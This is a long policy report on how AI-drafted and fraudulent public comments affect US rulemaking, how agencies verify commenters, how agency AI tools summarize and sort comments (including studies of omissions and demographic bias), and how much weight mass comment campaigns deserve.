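The Bay Area Council, a San Francisco Bay Area business group, organized a campaign against air-quality rules using the platform Speak4, which advertises AI features. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who said they had never sent the comments filed in their names. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company sent at least 85 of the letters, and that agency staff had recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters by a year. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the quarter of the campaign, and the council did not say what the money was for.

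The company's software may have sent all 85 letters, but the published evidence that letters were sent without consent covers only the ten people who denied sending theirs.

CiviClick also produced emails supporting a gas pipeline in North Carolina. E&E News reported in 2025 that two county commissioners replied to emails they thought were from constituents and learned that the people named had not sent them. Replying worked as a check because the replies reached those people. At South Coast, a reply to the shared CiviClick address would have gone to the company.

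The Ohio case concerns Crossroads Solar, a proposed 94-megawatt solar farm. The developer's vice president reviewed the public comments and found at least 34 with apparently false names or false claims to live in the county, Kowalski (2026) reported in *Are Faked Public Comments About To Tank An Ohio Solar Farm?* The developer had an interest in discrediting opponents, but Canary Media, which published the article, did its own check. According to Ohio Citizen Action's *Fake Comments Are Threatening a $98 Million Ohio Solar Project*, Canary Media searched voter and telephone listings and could confirm only one name, and an email to that person bounced.

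A missing listing is weak evidence about any one person, since a real resident may have moved recently, never registered to vote or kept an unlisted number. Those explanations become unlikely when nearly every name in a group is missing.

The Ohio Power Siting Board acknowledged the suspect comments but denied the permit, reasoning that substantial opposition existed regardless of them. It relied on the opposition of local governments, one of which had changed its position after a single trustee switched sides. After the developer removed duplicate, anonymous and unverifiable comments, nearly half of the remaining ones from people in nearby towns supported the project, according to Kowalski's *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments*. The board could reasonably have reached the same decision from the local governments' votes alone. But an agency that describes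 public opposition as substantial should say how many comments remain after it removes those it can't trust.

In 2026, 22 California state and local officials asked the state attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the South Coast and Bay Area campaigns, according to *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, a Sierra Club release on CleanTechnica. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have published findings on either campaign. Ohio regulators had done little about fake comments by August, according to *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), a summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. In all these cases the evidence comes mainly from reporters, advocates, developers and the agencies' own limited checks, whereas the New York investigators could compel companies to produce records.

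### Whether officials can recognize a machine's letter

In an October 2019 test, before ChatGPT, Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used the early language model GPT-2 to write comments on Idaho's request to change its Medicaid program. Weiss's software filed 1,001 of them on a federal website over four days, more than half of the 1,810 comments there, and Weiss then asked the agency to withdraw them. In a survey, 108 people who had practiced on easier examples judged whether a person or a machine had written Weiss's comments. They were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

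In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 35,000 emails on six policy issues to more than 7,000 state legislators. People had written half of the emails, and GPT-3 had written the rest. According to the Brennan Center, legislators answered both kinds at statistically indistinguishable rates on three issues. On the other three, they answered the AI emails less often, but by only 2% on average. Kreps and Kriner assumed that legislators would not spend time answering emails they thought a machine had written. But the reply rate is an indirect measure of suspicion, because an office might politely answer even the emails it suspects.

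Both experiments are now dated, because the models were far weaker than those of 2026 and few readers had seen much AI writing. Later tests have had more mixed results. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) asked 4,600 people to judge whether a person or AI had written personal profiles, such as those on dating and job sites, and they did little better than chance. They tended to treat first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer. These signs are unreliable in public comments, because Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI assistants often remove "I" from a real person's draft, and a fraudster can ask AI for a letter that mentions family.

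People who often use AI for writing seem to be considerably better at recognizing AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave 300 articles to such people, and the majority verdict of five of them was wrong on only one article, even though some of the AI texts had been run through tools meant to disguise them. Articles are longer than most comments, and an agency could not assign five readers to every comment. Still, experienced staff may recognize AI wording much better than the older experiments suggest.

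Recognizing AI writing would not tell agency staff who sent a comment. In Weiss's experiment, it would have identified the false comments, because software wrote all of them and people presumably wrote the rest. But in a 2026 docket, many honest commenters will also have used an AI assistant.

### When repeated wording stops being a clue

AI assistants make strangers' letters more alike and help organizers vary theirs, so repeated wording reveals less about who is behind a group of letters. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agency examines 1,000 groups of letters, 100 of which were each written by a single organizer. Before chatbots, 90% of the organized groups and 2% of the others share conspicuous wording. Staff who suspect an organizer whenever they see such wording would flag 90 organized groups and 18 others, so they would be right 83% of the time.

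Suppose that after chatbots arrive, organizers vary their letters, so only 30 of the 100 organized groups share conspicuous wording. Meanwhile, 180 of the 900 other groups now do too, because their writers used the same assistants. Staff who suspect every group with such wording would be right only 14% of the time, and they would overlook 70 organized groups. The example does not assume that fraud has become less common.

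The true percentages are unknown, but the Change.org petitions support the assumption that letters from people who don't know each other are becoming more alike. Even if an agency correctly suspects that similar letters were coordinated, it has identified only an organizer, and organizers often have signatures from real people.

AI also makes odd wording harder to interpret. The email thanking Nastri stood out because its sender had evidently not noticed who he was. A fraudster can ask an AI assistant to correct such mistakes, while an honest commenter may forget to fill in the assistant's placeholder for a name. Staff who look for strange phrases may then find mainly careless people rather than fraudsters.

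Information about how comments arrived is more reliable than their wording. Staff can identify a shared route when hundreds of letters come from one sending address or thousands arrive in the same second, even if the letters look different. An advocacy group that uploads its members' letters together produces the same pattern, so staff should treat it as a reason to ask the group how it obtained consent.

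### What each check can do

The Brennan Center recommends systems that verify a human is submitting a comment, taking into account privacy and the needs of people with disabilities. Regulations.gov has used one such system, Google's reCAPTCHA, since 2021. The table compares reCAPTCHA with other checks agencies could use.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost to the agency | Whom it may discourage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
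| reCAPTCHA | Simple software that files in bulk | People filing under false names, and AI that can pass the test | Low | Some people with visual impairments |
| Email confirmation | Invented addresses, and stolen names with the owner's real address | Addresses the organizer controls | Low | People without email, or who miss the message |
| Contacting a sample of senders | Stolen names, whoever wrote the text | Rare fakes and anyone who doesn't reply | Staff time for each contact | Few people |
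| Identity verification | Most stolen and invented names | People who sell or lend their identity | High, including data security | People without documents, or who need anonymity |
| Certification for groups that submit in bulk | Unknown groups claiming to have many members | Certified groups that falsify signatures | Moderate | Small or new groups |

With email confirmation, the agency sends a link to the address on a comment and files the comment only after someone clicks it. This would probably have stopped many comments filed in real people's names without their knowledge. It fails if an organizer creates the addresses, because the organizer's software can then click the links. An agency that uses email confirmation should also look for large numbers of new addresses at the same domain.

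Honest commenters can also fail these checks. If the resident asks an AI agent to file her letter, reCAPTCHA may block the submission even though she approved every word. The agency would then be rejecting a genuine comment because of how it was submitted, so it should offer another way to file.

Contacting senders works however the comments are worded, but only if people answer. To estimate the share of false comments to within about 10 percentage points, an agency needs roughly 100 replies from a random sample. At South Coast's response rate, that would mean contacting about 3,400 people, and the result could still be biased if the 3,300 who didn't reply differ from those who did.

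A smaller sample with persistent follow-up is better. Suppose staff choose 100 senders at random, try email, telephone and post, and reach 80, of whom eight deny sending the comment. The share of false comments in that sample is between 8%, if all 20 people they couldn't reach sent their comments, and 28%, if none did. That range is wide, but much narrower than the 2% to 99% that the same calculation gives for South Coast.

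Staff should sample each campaign separately, because one organizer may have obtained real signatures while another invented them. If 5% of the comments from a template are false, asking 60 senders will turn up at least one false comment 95% of the time, provided they all answer truthfully. The agency should keep the contact details it needs for this. When South Coast AQMD (2025) posted 66 messages opposing the rules, it removed email addresses and telephone numbers, which protects the senders but means that only the agency can contact them to check.

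A public name search, like the one Schneiderman published, costs less. A similar site for the South Coast comments, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, lets people search for their own names among the opponents of the rules. It can find victims whom a sample would miss, but it can't estimate their share, because it only reaches people who hear about the site and bother to search.

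Requiring commenters to verify their identity would catch the most false names, but it would also discourage the most real people from commenting. Bridget Dooling, one of the Brookings researchers, told Nextgov/FCW that with such a requirement "a number of people will just not comment". She also questioned whether having one's name on a false comment is harmful enough to justify making it harder for everyone to take part. The people in the Bay Area who found their names on letters they had not written would probably consider the harm more serious. One called the letter a forgery and an invasion of privacy.

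Identity checks could easily keep out more genuine comments than false ones. Suppose a docket has 6,000 genuine comments and 600 false ones, and the checks stop every false comment but deter a fifth of the genuine commenters. The agency would lose 1,200 genuine comments to remove 600 false ones. The checks would also deter some people more than others. For example, a train driver who knows that crews lack training for gas leaks may write only if the employer can't find out.

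South Coast is considering replacing an open email inbox with a secure comment portal, a form that the agency controls. A sender can type any name into an ordinary email, and a portal would let staff apply email confirmation or another check before accepting a comment. But some of the messages that South Coast posted were only a line or two long, and people who write that briefly might give up if they first had to create an account. The agency could avoid this by asking only for a confirmed email address.

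In 2021, the General Services Administration added a separate way for certified organizations to submit their members' comments in bulk. Certification shows who is responsible for the comments, but it doesn't prove that each person agreed to them, since the lead generators in the net neutrality case were real companies too. An agency should also require a record of when and how each person agreed, and contact a few of those people itself.

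The value of checking who sent a comment depends on how the agency will use it. Officials who plan to cite 20,000 emails as evidence of public opposition need to check the senders, but they can often check a factual claim directly. If someone writes that a crossing floods every spring, staff can ask the county's road department, whoever the sender is. Steve Balla, who worked on the 2021 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, told Nextgov/FCW that the law does not require agencies to base their responses on who submitted a comment.

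## Sorting and summarizing comments with AI

After staff have grouped the copies and checked some of the senders, they still have to find out what the remaining letters say. For the gas-train rule, that could mean thousands of letters with several claims each. Some agencies now have a language model read the comments first. It sorts them by topic, labels them as for or against, and drafts summaries for officials, so the software partly determines whether anyone at the agency learns about the flooded crossing.

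### Which agencies use AI to read comments

*Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*, an entry in the AI inventory of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), describes a tool used on comments about a proposal to improve Head Start, the federal preschool program. A language model tagged passages by topic, sentiment and intent, such as asking a question or making a suggestion, and then drafted a summary for each topic. Policy experts chose most of the topics. Head Start staff reviewed the comments topic by topic and refined the drafts. HHS retired the tool in February 2024.

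The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a rule, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorize comments and detect their sentiment. The summary does not describe how staff at either agency check the results.

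Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a Department of Energy laboratory, built CommentNEPA for comments on environmental reviews, which the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires for many federal projects and some rules. Route Fifty's *How a national lab is using data and AI* (2025) reports that users at several agencies were testing the laboratory's permitting tools, including CommentNEPA, by August 2025. Users can see which passages the software drew on and change its output. In June 2026, PNNL still listed CommentNEPA among the tools it was preparing for federal, state and local agencies (PNNL, 2026).

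Nobody has a reliable count of the agencies involved. Spangher and colleagues report at least seven. *When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, gives a figure of at least ten, but its examples include the CDC and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, both of which are part of HHS.

Official inventories probably miss some of this work. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report off-the-shelf commercial AI in consolidated form, so when an official pastes comments into a general chatbot, that use may never appear as a separate entry. Comment tools also tend to fall outside the "high-impact" category, for which OMB requires extra safeguards. Government Executive (2026) reports that agencies put 445 uses in that category in the 2025 inventory. The Department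 of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* lists no high-impact uses, although the workshop paper names Interior among the agencies that analyze comments with language models. In *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns* (Rodriguez, 2025), lawyers said it was hard to learn how, when and why environmental agencies use AI.

### From letters to summaries

A typical tool extracts the claims from each letter, sorts them by topic, summarizes each topic and flags the points that need a reply. CommentNEPA follows most of these steps. According to PNNL's *CommentNEPA* (2025), a set of conference slides, a model first summarizes each letter and extracts its concerns with supporting quotations. It then sorts the concerns into "bins", which staff can define in advance, and summarizes each bin with references to the original letters.

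The developers split the work into small tasks because a single chat prompt had given inconsistent results. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (Raab, Nally and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software writes several prompts for each task and uses the best-rated ones more often. A second set of prompts rates the work, and the software adjusts those ratings to agree with occasional expert ratings. It also stores every prompt and output, so an official who doubts a summary can trace it back to the letter.

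That record makes it easy to catch claims the software has distorted, but it helps much less with claims the software never extracted, because nothing in the summary would make the official suspicious.

PNNL measured this risk on 250 letters about a solar energy plan and a migratory bird proposal, in which experts had already marked the passages that counted as comments. CommentNEPA found only about 20% of the text the experts had marked, though about 78% of the text it selected matched theirs. It missed more in longer documents.

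The 20% figure may understate the share of concerns the tool caught, because experts tend to mark whole passages while the model picks short quotations, and one quotation can be enough to record a concern. The test also ran without the expert feedback that the tool is designed to learn from. But the drop in long documents suggests that the tool could miss unusual claims, which may appear on page 12 of an engineer's letter.

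Omissions at this step do the most harm to claims that few people make, because the tool has fewer chances to catch them. Suppose a tool catches each mention of a claim 70% of the time. If only the resident mentions the flooded crossing, the tool has a 30% chance of missing it. If five people mention it and the misses are independent, the chance of missing all five is about 0.2%.

A claim can also disappear when a model assigns topics to comments. *When Models Disagree* tested how well four models sorted comments to the Food and Nutrition Service on a rule that set minimum stocks of healthy food for shops that accept food benefits. The models chose from 17 categories developed by nutrition researchers, and the table shows how often their choices matched human labels on 150 comments.

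| Model | Correct on support or opposition | Correct on main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 55% |
| Mistral Medium | 92% | 41% |

The models are much better at the CDC's task, judging a commenter's position, than at identifying the argument. An agency that tested only positions could choose any of the four without learning that they sort the same comments differently. *When Models Disagree* also let the models make up their own topics. They averaged between 137 and 237 different labels each, and all four agreed on the theme of only 1.4% of the comments, compared with 29.9% when the categories were fixed. The researchers argue that the fixed categories partly hid the disagreements, because a comment that makes several points still has to go into one category.

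One convenience-store worker wrote that perishable food would spoil if the agency required stores to keep a certain number of items on display at all times. Three models filed the comment under the burden on small stores or businesses, and one under inventory waste. All these labels are defensible, but an official who reads only a label about burden would not learn about the spoilage.

This evidence comes from one technical docket that predates chatbots. Two of the models were recent when the researchers tested them, but Google and OpenAI have since released stronger ones. Topic accuracy also depends on whose reading counts as correct. In a separate exercise, the only human reader changed 21 of 40 labels after seeing what the models had written. Nine of the new labels expressed ideas that were in none of the models' output, which suggests that a person reading alongside the software can add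 ideas, though the exercise did not measure whether the new labels were better.

### When the same comment comes from a different person

Two studies tested whether AI summaries of a comment depend on who appears to have written it. In *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) took 182 comments on Interior and Environmental Protection Agency proposals and replaced the writers' identities with invented ones. They made these from 16 names, which suggested different races and genders, and two occupations, financial analyst and street vendor. Eight models from four companies, all available to federal agencies, then produced over 106,000 summaries.

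Only the commenter's occupation made a consistent difference to the summaries. When the same comment came from a street vendor instead of a financial analyst, the summary was about 1% less similar in meaning to the original, and its language was 0.7 school grades simpler. Its tone was also about 3% more positive, so an objection might read as slightly milder. All eight models preserved less of the street vendor's meaning, with a gap of about 1.3% for Anthropic's models and 0.9% for Google's. Gender had no effect, and race had no effect that persisted when the researchers changed the names or the prompt.

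Most of these differences are minor rephrasings, which would rarely affect a rule. In a more worrying case, one model summarized an EPA comment in detail when it had no name attached, but wrote "No further substantive feedback was provided" when the same text was attributed to a street vendor. An average difference of 1% can hide a few comments whose summaries omit all their substance, and the study's automatic similarity scores do not measure how many arguments were left out.

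The models also tracked strong, well-organized arguments more closely than weak ones. Adding spelling and grammar mistakes had almost no effect, so a commenter gains little from asking an assistant just to fix typos. The occupational gap appeared to widen for weaker comments, but that result was exploratory, and the researchers call for a dedicated study.

The workshop paper reached a harsher conclusion. Its researchers summarized 10,000 federal comments, first without demographic details and then with varied age, gender, education, political affiliation and location. They report that gendered phrases such as "She urges" appeared only for women, that the strength of criticism changed, and that political affiliation changed how the summaries framed a comment. On their own scale, where 1 means demographic details make no difference, the models averaged below 0.5.

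These results conflict on gender, perhaps because the studies measured different things. The choice of pronoun in a summary may not affect its content, and the 182-comment study did not measure pronouns. The workshop paper describes its results as initial, and its abstract does not explain how the researchers calculated the 0-to-1 score, so it is hard to say how much a score of 0.5 would matter to a commenter. The 182-comment study is the better guide to the size of the effect because its researchers registered their plan in advance and reported each measure separately.

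As a precaution, agencies can easily remove names and signature lines before summarizing, but they should keep occupations mentioned in the body of a letter. An official needs to know that the person describing crew training drives trains.

### Minority views and majority positions

When a model summarizes a whole topic, it has to leave most comments out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, a working paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, is the largest test of how well models write such summaries. The researchers collected opinions from 3,000 people on ten questions. Another 4,500 people judged how representative, informative and neutral summaries of those opinions were, and said whether they would approve the summaries for use in policymaking.

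The researchers used the judgments to train a small model that predicts how a person would rate a summary, then used it to evaluate 18 language models, which persistently under-represented minority positions. The order of the opinions can also bias the result, according to the paper. An agency's summary could therefore depend on whether a campaign's letters arrived before or after everyone else's. Staff can check for this by shuffling the comments, running the summary again and seeing which points appear or disappear.

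These opinions were not regulatory comments, and the Stanford test did not measure whether summaries leave out rare facts, which are different from minority positions. The resident by the railway holds the majority position on gas trains, but only she mentioned the flooded crossing. Summaries that favor what many people say would probably leave that out too.

A model that drafts policy may follow the majority even more directly. Raso's *AI-Generated Regulation* (American Enterprise Institute, January 2025) compares a final rule drafted by a generative AI model with the one the Department of Transportation issued. The model's recommendations depended too much on how many commenters supported a position and too little on their evidence and reasoning. Its explanations were also thinner than an agency rule requires.

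This test covered one model and one rule almost two years ago, and Raso expected later models to improve. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat with current models. A repeat would be worth doing because, according to Skerry's *Don’t Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, the same department has since announced plans to draft rules with Google's Gemini.

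In a simple repeat, researchers could give a model the same arguments on both sides of a proposal and ask for a recommendation, then add a hundred reworded copies of one side's letter and ask again. If the recommendation changed, the model would be treating the extra letters as evidence.

### When AI writes the comments and reads them

If AI models both write many of the comments and summarize them, their tendencies could reinforce each other. AI assistants would supply the usual arguments, and the agency's software would rank those arguments highest because they are familiar, frequent or written in a style it favors. Researchers have measured parts of this process separately.

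| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Models make similar arguments | Measured in the debate essays that Kim and colleagues compared |
| AI evaluators prefer common arguments and AI prose | Measured in the same essays |
| AI summaries under-represent minority positions | Measured on opinions about ten deliberation questions |
| AI-drafted policy follows the number of comments | Observed in one test of one rule |
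| Summarizers favor AI-drafted comments over human ones | Inferred from the evaluators' preferences |
| The effects combine and change a final rule | Inferred |

The inference is plausible but could fail, because an evaluator chooses the better of two essays, while a summarizer has to report what each letter says. Different models sorted the food-benefit comments very differently, so two agencies using different tools might overlook different things. An agency that uses the same model as most commenters could face a greater risk, but nobody appears to have tested that either.

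Skerry warns that a flood of AI-written comments could cause "model collapse" in an agency's analysis. The concern is sound, because a summary of thousands of letters with the same five arguments will be poor however good the model is. But the term usually refers to models getting worse when developers train them on other models' output. A tool that only reads comments doesn't learn from them in this way, and CommentNEPA adjusts its prompts without retraining the model.

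Researchers could test the combined effect of AI drafting and AI summarizing by putting the same unusual fact into letters that people wrote themselves and into AI-drafted versions of those letters, then summarizing both sets with several models. The comparison would show whether summaries omit the fact more often when AI drafted the letter, and whether it matters if the same model drafted and summarized it.

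### The case for using these tools

PNNL estimates that experts spend about five minutes on each comment, and thousands of hours on the largest environmental reviews. CommentNEPA took about five minutes to process all 250 test letters. The Department of Energy claims in slides that experts who use the laboratory's platform see efficiency gains of up to 50%, but that figure covers searching old documents and drafting as well as reading comments.

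Raso criticized AI-drafted rules but was more optimistic about summaries, which Raso thought would make staff less likely to overlook important comments. Even a tool that misses many comments can help in this way. If staff have time to read only 500 of 6,000 letters, chosen at random, they have an 8% chance of seeing the one about the flooded crossing. A tool that processes every letter and catches 70% of unusual claims would do far better. It would do worse than staff who read everything, so the benefit depends on how many letters staff would otherwise read.

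Agencies may also worry that people will object to software reading their letters. *Public Segmentation and the Impact of AI Use in E‐Rulemaking* (Andreu Perez, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized experiments on reactions to mass comments, with 149 and 250 people. In the second, agency staff, AI, or both reviewed the comments. Participants rated how likely they were to comment, whether they considered the resulting rule legitimate, and how much they trusted the agency. Their answers varied with how involved they felt in the issue, but not with the use of AI.

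This is mildly reassuring, but with about 80 people for each review method, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants were also reacting to AI as a way to manage repetitive comments, and they had not learned that software had left out something they wrote. People who discover that may feel differently. Raab and colleagues warn that agencies risk losing public trust if AI misconstrues or ignores comments.

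### Auditing a tool

An agency can measure how many rare claims its own tool loses by adding new ones to an old docket. People who know the subject should write about 100 claims that appear nowhere in the docket, each specific and relevant enough to need a reply. They should do this without a model, because a model would probably write claims that are easy for models to detect. Staff would then insert each claim into a real letter, varying the letter's length, the claim's position, the writer's stated occupation and whether an AI assistant had tidied the text.

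The agency would next run its whole process several times, with the comments in a different order each time, and record which claims survive each step. Human coders who don't know about the planted claims would work through the same comments in the time the agency would normally allow. The table uses invented numbers to show what the results might look like.

| Step | Claims in short letters (of 50) | Claims in long letters (of 50) |
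|---|---|---|
| Tool extracts the claim | 47 | 32 |
| Tool assigns it to a suitable topic | 45 | 30 |
| Topic summary mentions it | 12 | 6 |
| Tool lists it as needing a reply | 41 | 26 |
| Human coders list it as needing a reply | 42 | 37 |

In this example, the tool does about as well as the coders on short letters but misses many more claims in long ones, so staff should read the long letters themselves. The topic summaries mention only 18 of the 100 claims, which does little harm if staff use the extracted claims to list the points needing a reply. A list built from the summaries would omit most of the rare claims.

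People should do the scoring, because the Stanford researchers found that language models' ratings of summaries agree only weakly with human ratings. A person can also quickly check whether a known claim appears in a list. The agency should rerun the audit whenever the supplier changes the model, since a new version may miss different claims.

Staff can check for claims the tool missed in a live docket by reading a random sample of the letters in which it found nothing unusual. Planted claims can't show these misses. If staff read 200 letters and find no missed claims, the tool has probably missed one in fewer than 1.5% of such letters, which could still be up to 90 letters out of six thousand.

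Running a second model can show staff which comments to read more closely. *When Models Disagree* recommends having people read the comments that models interpret differently. With the fixed categories, the four models split three or four ways on the main argument, or disagreed about the commenter's position, in 266 of the 1,260 comments, few enough to read by hand. This method won't catch a claim that every model misses.

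## Deciding how much weight similar comments deserve

After sorting the comments, officials have to decide how much weight to give them. Six thousand similar letters against the gas trains could count as six thousand objections, as one, or as something in between. *Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs* (Herz, 2021) asked what mass comments add if they mostly repeat each other and agencies read comments without counting them. Agencies faced that question with form letters long before chatbots, and how they handled those letters suggests how they will treat similar AI-drafted ones.

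### What mass campaigns have achieved

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has the clearest record of mass comment campaigns because it posts one labeled example from each. Using those labels, Potter found campaigns on 57 of the 359 rules that EPA proposed from 2007 to 2014 (*More than spam?*, Brookings, 2017). More than half of the campaigns simply asked EPA to finish the rule as proposed.

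In *Lost in the Flood?* (2022), Steven Balla and three colleagues studied how EPA responded to mass comment campaigns. A co-author described an earlier version of the study in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019). For 21 rules, the researchers searched EPA's published responses for references to 720 campaigns and 417 comments from companies and other organizations, then compared the changes commenters requested with the changes EPA made.

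| | Mass campaigns | Comments from organizations |
|---|---|---|
| EPA acknowledged the comment | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of references to it | 3 | 14 |
| Match between requested and actual changes | 26% | 42% |

The comparison of changes covered five points: whom the rule regulated, which substances it covered, what outcomes it required, when it took effect, and how companies had to monitor and report. Of the comments, 19% matched the final rule on all five points and 54% matched it on none. The published article extends the study to 1,049 campaigns and 22 rules. It found that EPA cited campaigns less often than other comments, and that campaigns' requests were especially unlikely to match the final rule.

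EPA had good reason to cite campaigns less. Campaign letters averaged 223 words, while one consumer group's comment on the power-plant rule had 16 pages of data and recommendations. The gap in changes is harder to interpret because environmental campaigns mostly asked for stricter rules, while companies often asked for later deadlines or less paperwork, which an agency can probably grant more easily. A match between a comment and a change also doesn't show that the comment caused the change.

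Devin Judge-Lord, a political scientist, argues in *Policy Influence* that studies like this one compare the wrong things. The Sierra Club's lawyers write its technical comments and its digital staff write its form letters, so EPA may cite the lawyers more often even if the form letters helped the lawyers. Judge-Lord therefore grouped commenters into coalitions that wanted the same outcome. Research assistants scored each coalition's success from −2 (the rule moved in the opposite direction) to 2 (the agency did most of what the coalition asked).

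In the main analysis of 228 coalitions, campaigns did not reliably improve the score, and the estimates varied widely across statistical models. Coalitions that supported the agency's proposal scored about 1.5 points higher than those that opposed it, whether or not they campaigned.

Public-interest coalitions that campaigned did worse than those that didn't, but the campaigns probably weren't the cause. Advocacy groups often campaign when they expect to lose, because campaigning also helps them find supporters and donors for the next dispute. The study could also have missed a real effect because its sample is small, its scores prioritize changes in the rule's text over delays, and officials who expect a campaign may adjust a proposal before they publish it.

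Large numbers of comments can also help an agency defend what it already wants to do. According to Potter, an EPA official told a House committee in 2011 that more than 800,000 comments supported a clean air rule. About two thirds of them came from campaigns. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has been more cautious, writing that a rough count for and against may give "insight as to public interest in a topic", but that it must base its decision on the facts and the law.

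### Who produces the numbers

*Why Do Agencies (Sometimes) Get So Much Mail?* (Judge-Lord, 2021) collected about 58 million comments on rules from 2005 to 2020 and identified the organizations behind more than 40 million of them. Software looked for shared ten-word phrases, and researchers identified the organization behind each text with at least 100 copies. The 58 million far exceeds Marcum and Paine's total, presumably because it includes copies that agencies counted but did not post.

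Campaigns targeted only 816 of the 42,426 dockets open for comment, but those dockets drew 99% of the comments. Ten organizations, nine of them environmental groups, mobilized 44% of all comments. The top 100 mobilized 75% according to the paper's results section, but over 80% according to its abstract. In a hand-coded sample, public-interest coalitions led 183 of the 244 campaigns and averaged about 205,000 comments each, compared with about 50,000 for private-interest coalitions.

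Judge-Lord concludes that campaigns mostly bring in broader interests than those of the businesses that usually dominate rulemaking, and that deceptive campaigns are rare. But the data come from Regulations.gov, so they leave out the Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality proceeding, where the best-documented fraud took place.

Some campaigns with real signatures still inflated their numbers. Energy Citizens and Energy Nation, two groups whose websites the American Petroleum Institute paid for, sent slightly different letters on an offshore drilling plan. Mostly the same people had signed both letters, and each group submitted many of the signatures twice. An official who counted letters could have counted the same person four times.

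A campaign's letters can also contain evidence against its own position. In 2016, the payday lender Axcess Financial had shop staff collect customers' comments against a proposed limit on short-term loans. One customer wanted to keep getting loans so they could have time to start repaying the earlier ones. That suggests Axcess was lending people money to repay their existing loans, a practice the rule aimed to restrict and Axcess denied. An official who read one sample letter and recorded the total number would have missed this evidence.

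### What scholars think mass comments are worth

Stuart Shulman, who studied email campaigns to agencies, thought they did more harm than good. In University of Pittsburgh's *Internet is shifting how public participates in regulatory process*, Shulman warned that groups sending near-identical emails might be "inadvertently petitioning themselves into obscurity". Agency staff who receive thousands of messages without new information come to expect less from the public. *The Case Against Mass E-mails* offers a "theory of perverse incentives", in which interest groups use online campaigns to raise awareness and money. Campaigns can do both without telling the agency anything useful.

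Shulman's alternative, in *The Internet Still Might (but Probably Won't) Change Everything* (2004), was to encourage large and varied collections of comments and build tools to analyze them. AI assistants could make this harder because their letters vary in wording but repeat the same few arguments. Staff who read many such letters may expect little from any polished letter, including one from a resident who supplied every fact herself.

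Mendelson (2011) argues in *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail* that agencies should take comments about values seriously, because Congress often leaves agencies to make value judgments that fall outside their technical expertise. For example, scientists can estimate how many cancers a lower limit on arsenic in drinking water would prevent, but they can't determine how much risk people should have to accept. Mendelson worries that agencies discount comments about values even when they receive many. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission received over a million comments on its plan to loosen limits on media ownership. About 99.9% opposed the plan, but the commission kept to it.

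Mendelson thinks a large number of serious comments might prompt an agency to investigate and deliberate further, but does not want comments to work as a binding vote. If agencies won't do that, Mendelson says they should openly admit that public participation has a limited role. In *Should Mass Comments Count?* (2013), Mendelson suggested that agencies reply briefly to mass comments, limit how often one person can file the same text, and disclose which groups sponsor commenting websites.

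On Mendelson's view, it matters little whether a chatbot wrote a letter if a real person holds the preference it expresses. But the chatbot may have changed that preference, since heavy chatbot users wrote more neutral essays in the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues. Chatbots may also leave out the values Mendelson wants agencies to hear, since arguments from values were rare among the claims gpt-5-mini produced in Spangher and colleagues' test. An agency can reasonably count such letters as evidence of which side people take, but should be careful about treating the reasons in them as the writers' own.

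Mendelson also argues, in *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* (The Regulatory Review), that a commenter's identity can matter. An official writing disability rules, for example, should care that a commenter uses a prosthetic leg. An AI assistant that removes personal details to make a letter sound more formal could remove that fact.

Farina, Newhart and Heidt wrote *Rulemaking vs. Democracy* (2013) partly in reply to Mendelson. They distinguish preferences by how well informed and carefully formed they are, and argue that rulemaking should value only those that meet a reasonable standard. In a passage that Jotwell quotes, they write that rulemaking's legal requirements reduce the risk of errors from "low-information, low-thought decision making". They ran Regulation Room, a website where people could discuss live proposals, and concluded that agencies must balance "more"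 against "better" participation. They also argue that a government should not encourage participation it does not value.

Two EPA lawyers, Garbow and McDermott (2014), disagreed in *Comments on "Rulemaking vs. Democracy"*. When asked what kind of participation agencies should value, they answered "All of it," reasoning that easy comments do not prevent people from writing detailed ones.

The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was also more hopeful about ordinary commenters. According to Judge-Lord, Cuéllar found in 2005 that members of the public raised important concerns that interest groups had not. Cuéllar proposed making it easier for individuals to comment and helping them write more sophisticated comments. Farina and colleagues also wanted better comments, but were willing to make commenting take more effort to get them.

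An AI assistant provides much of what Cuéllar hoped for at almost no cost. But polished writing is now weaker evidence that a commenter understands the issue, so officials can no longer apply Farina and colleagues' standard by judging the prose. They have to look for information that must have come from the commenter, such as the date a crossing last flooded.

### The effective number of comments

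Some of the disagreement about volume concerns values, but some of it has a mathematical answer. When people are estimating a fact, the effective number of comments measures how much evidence a large set of related answers provides.

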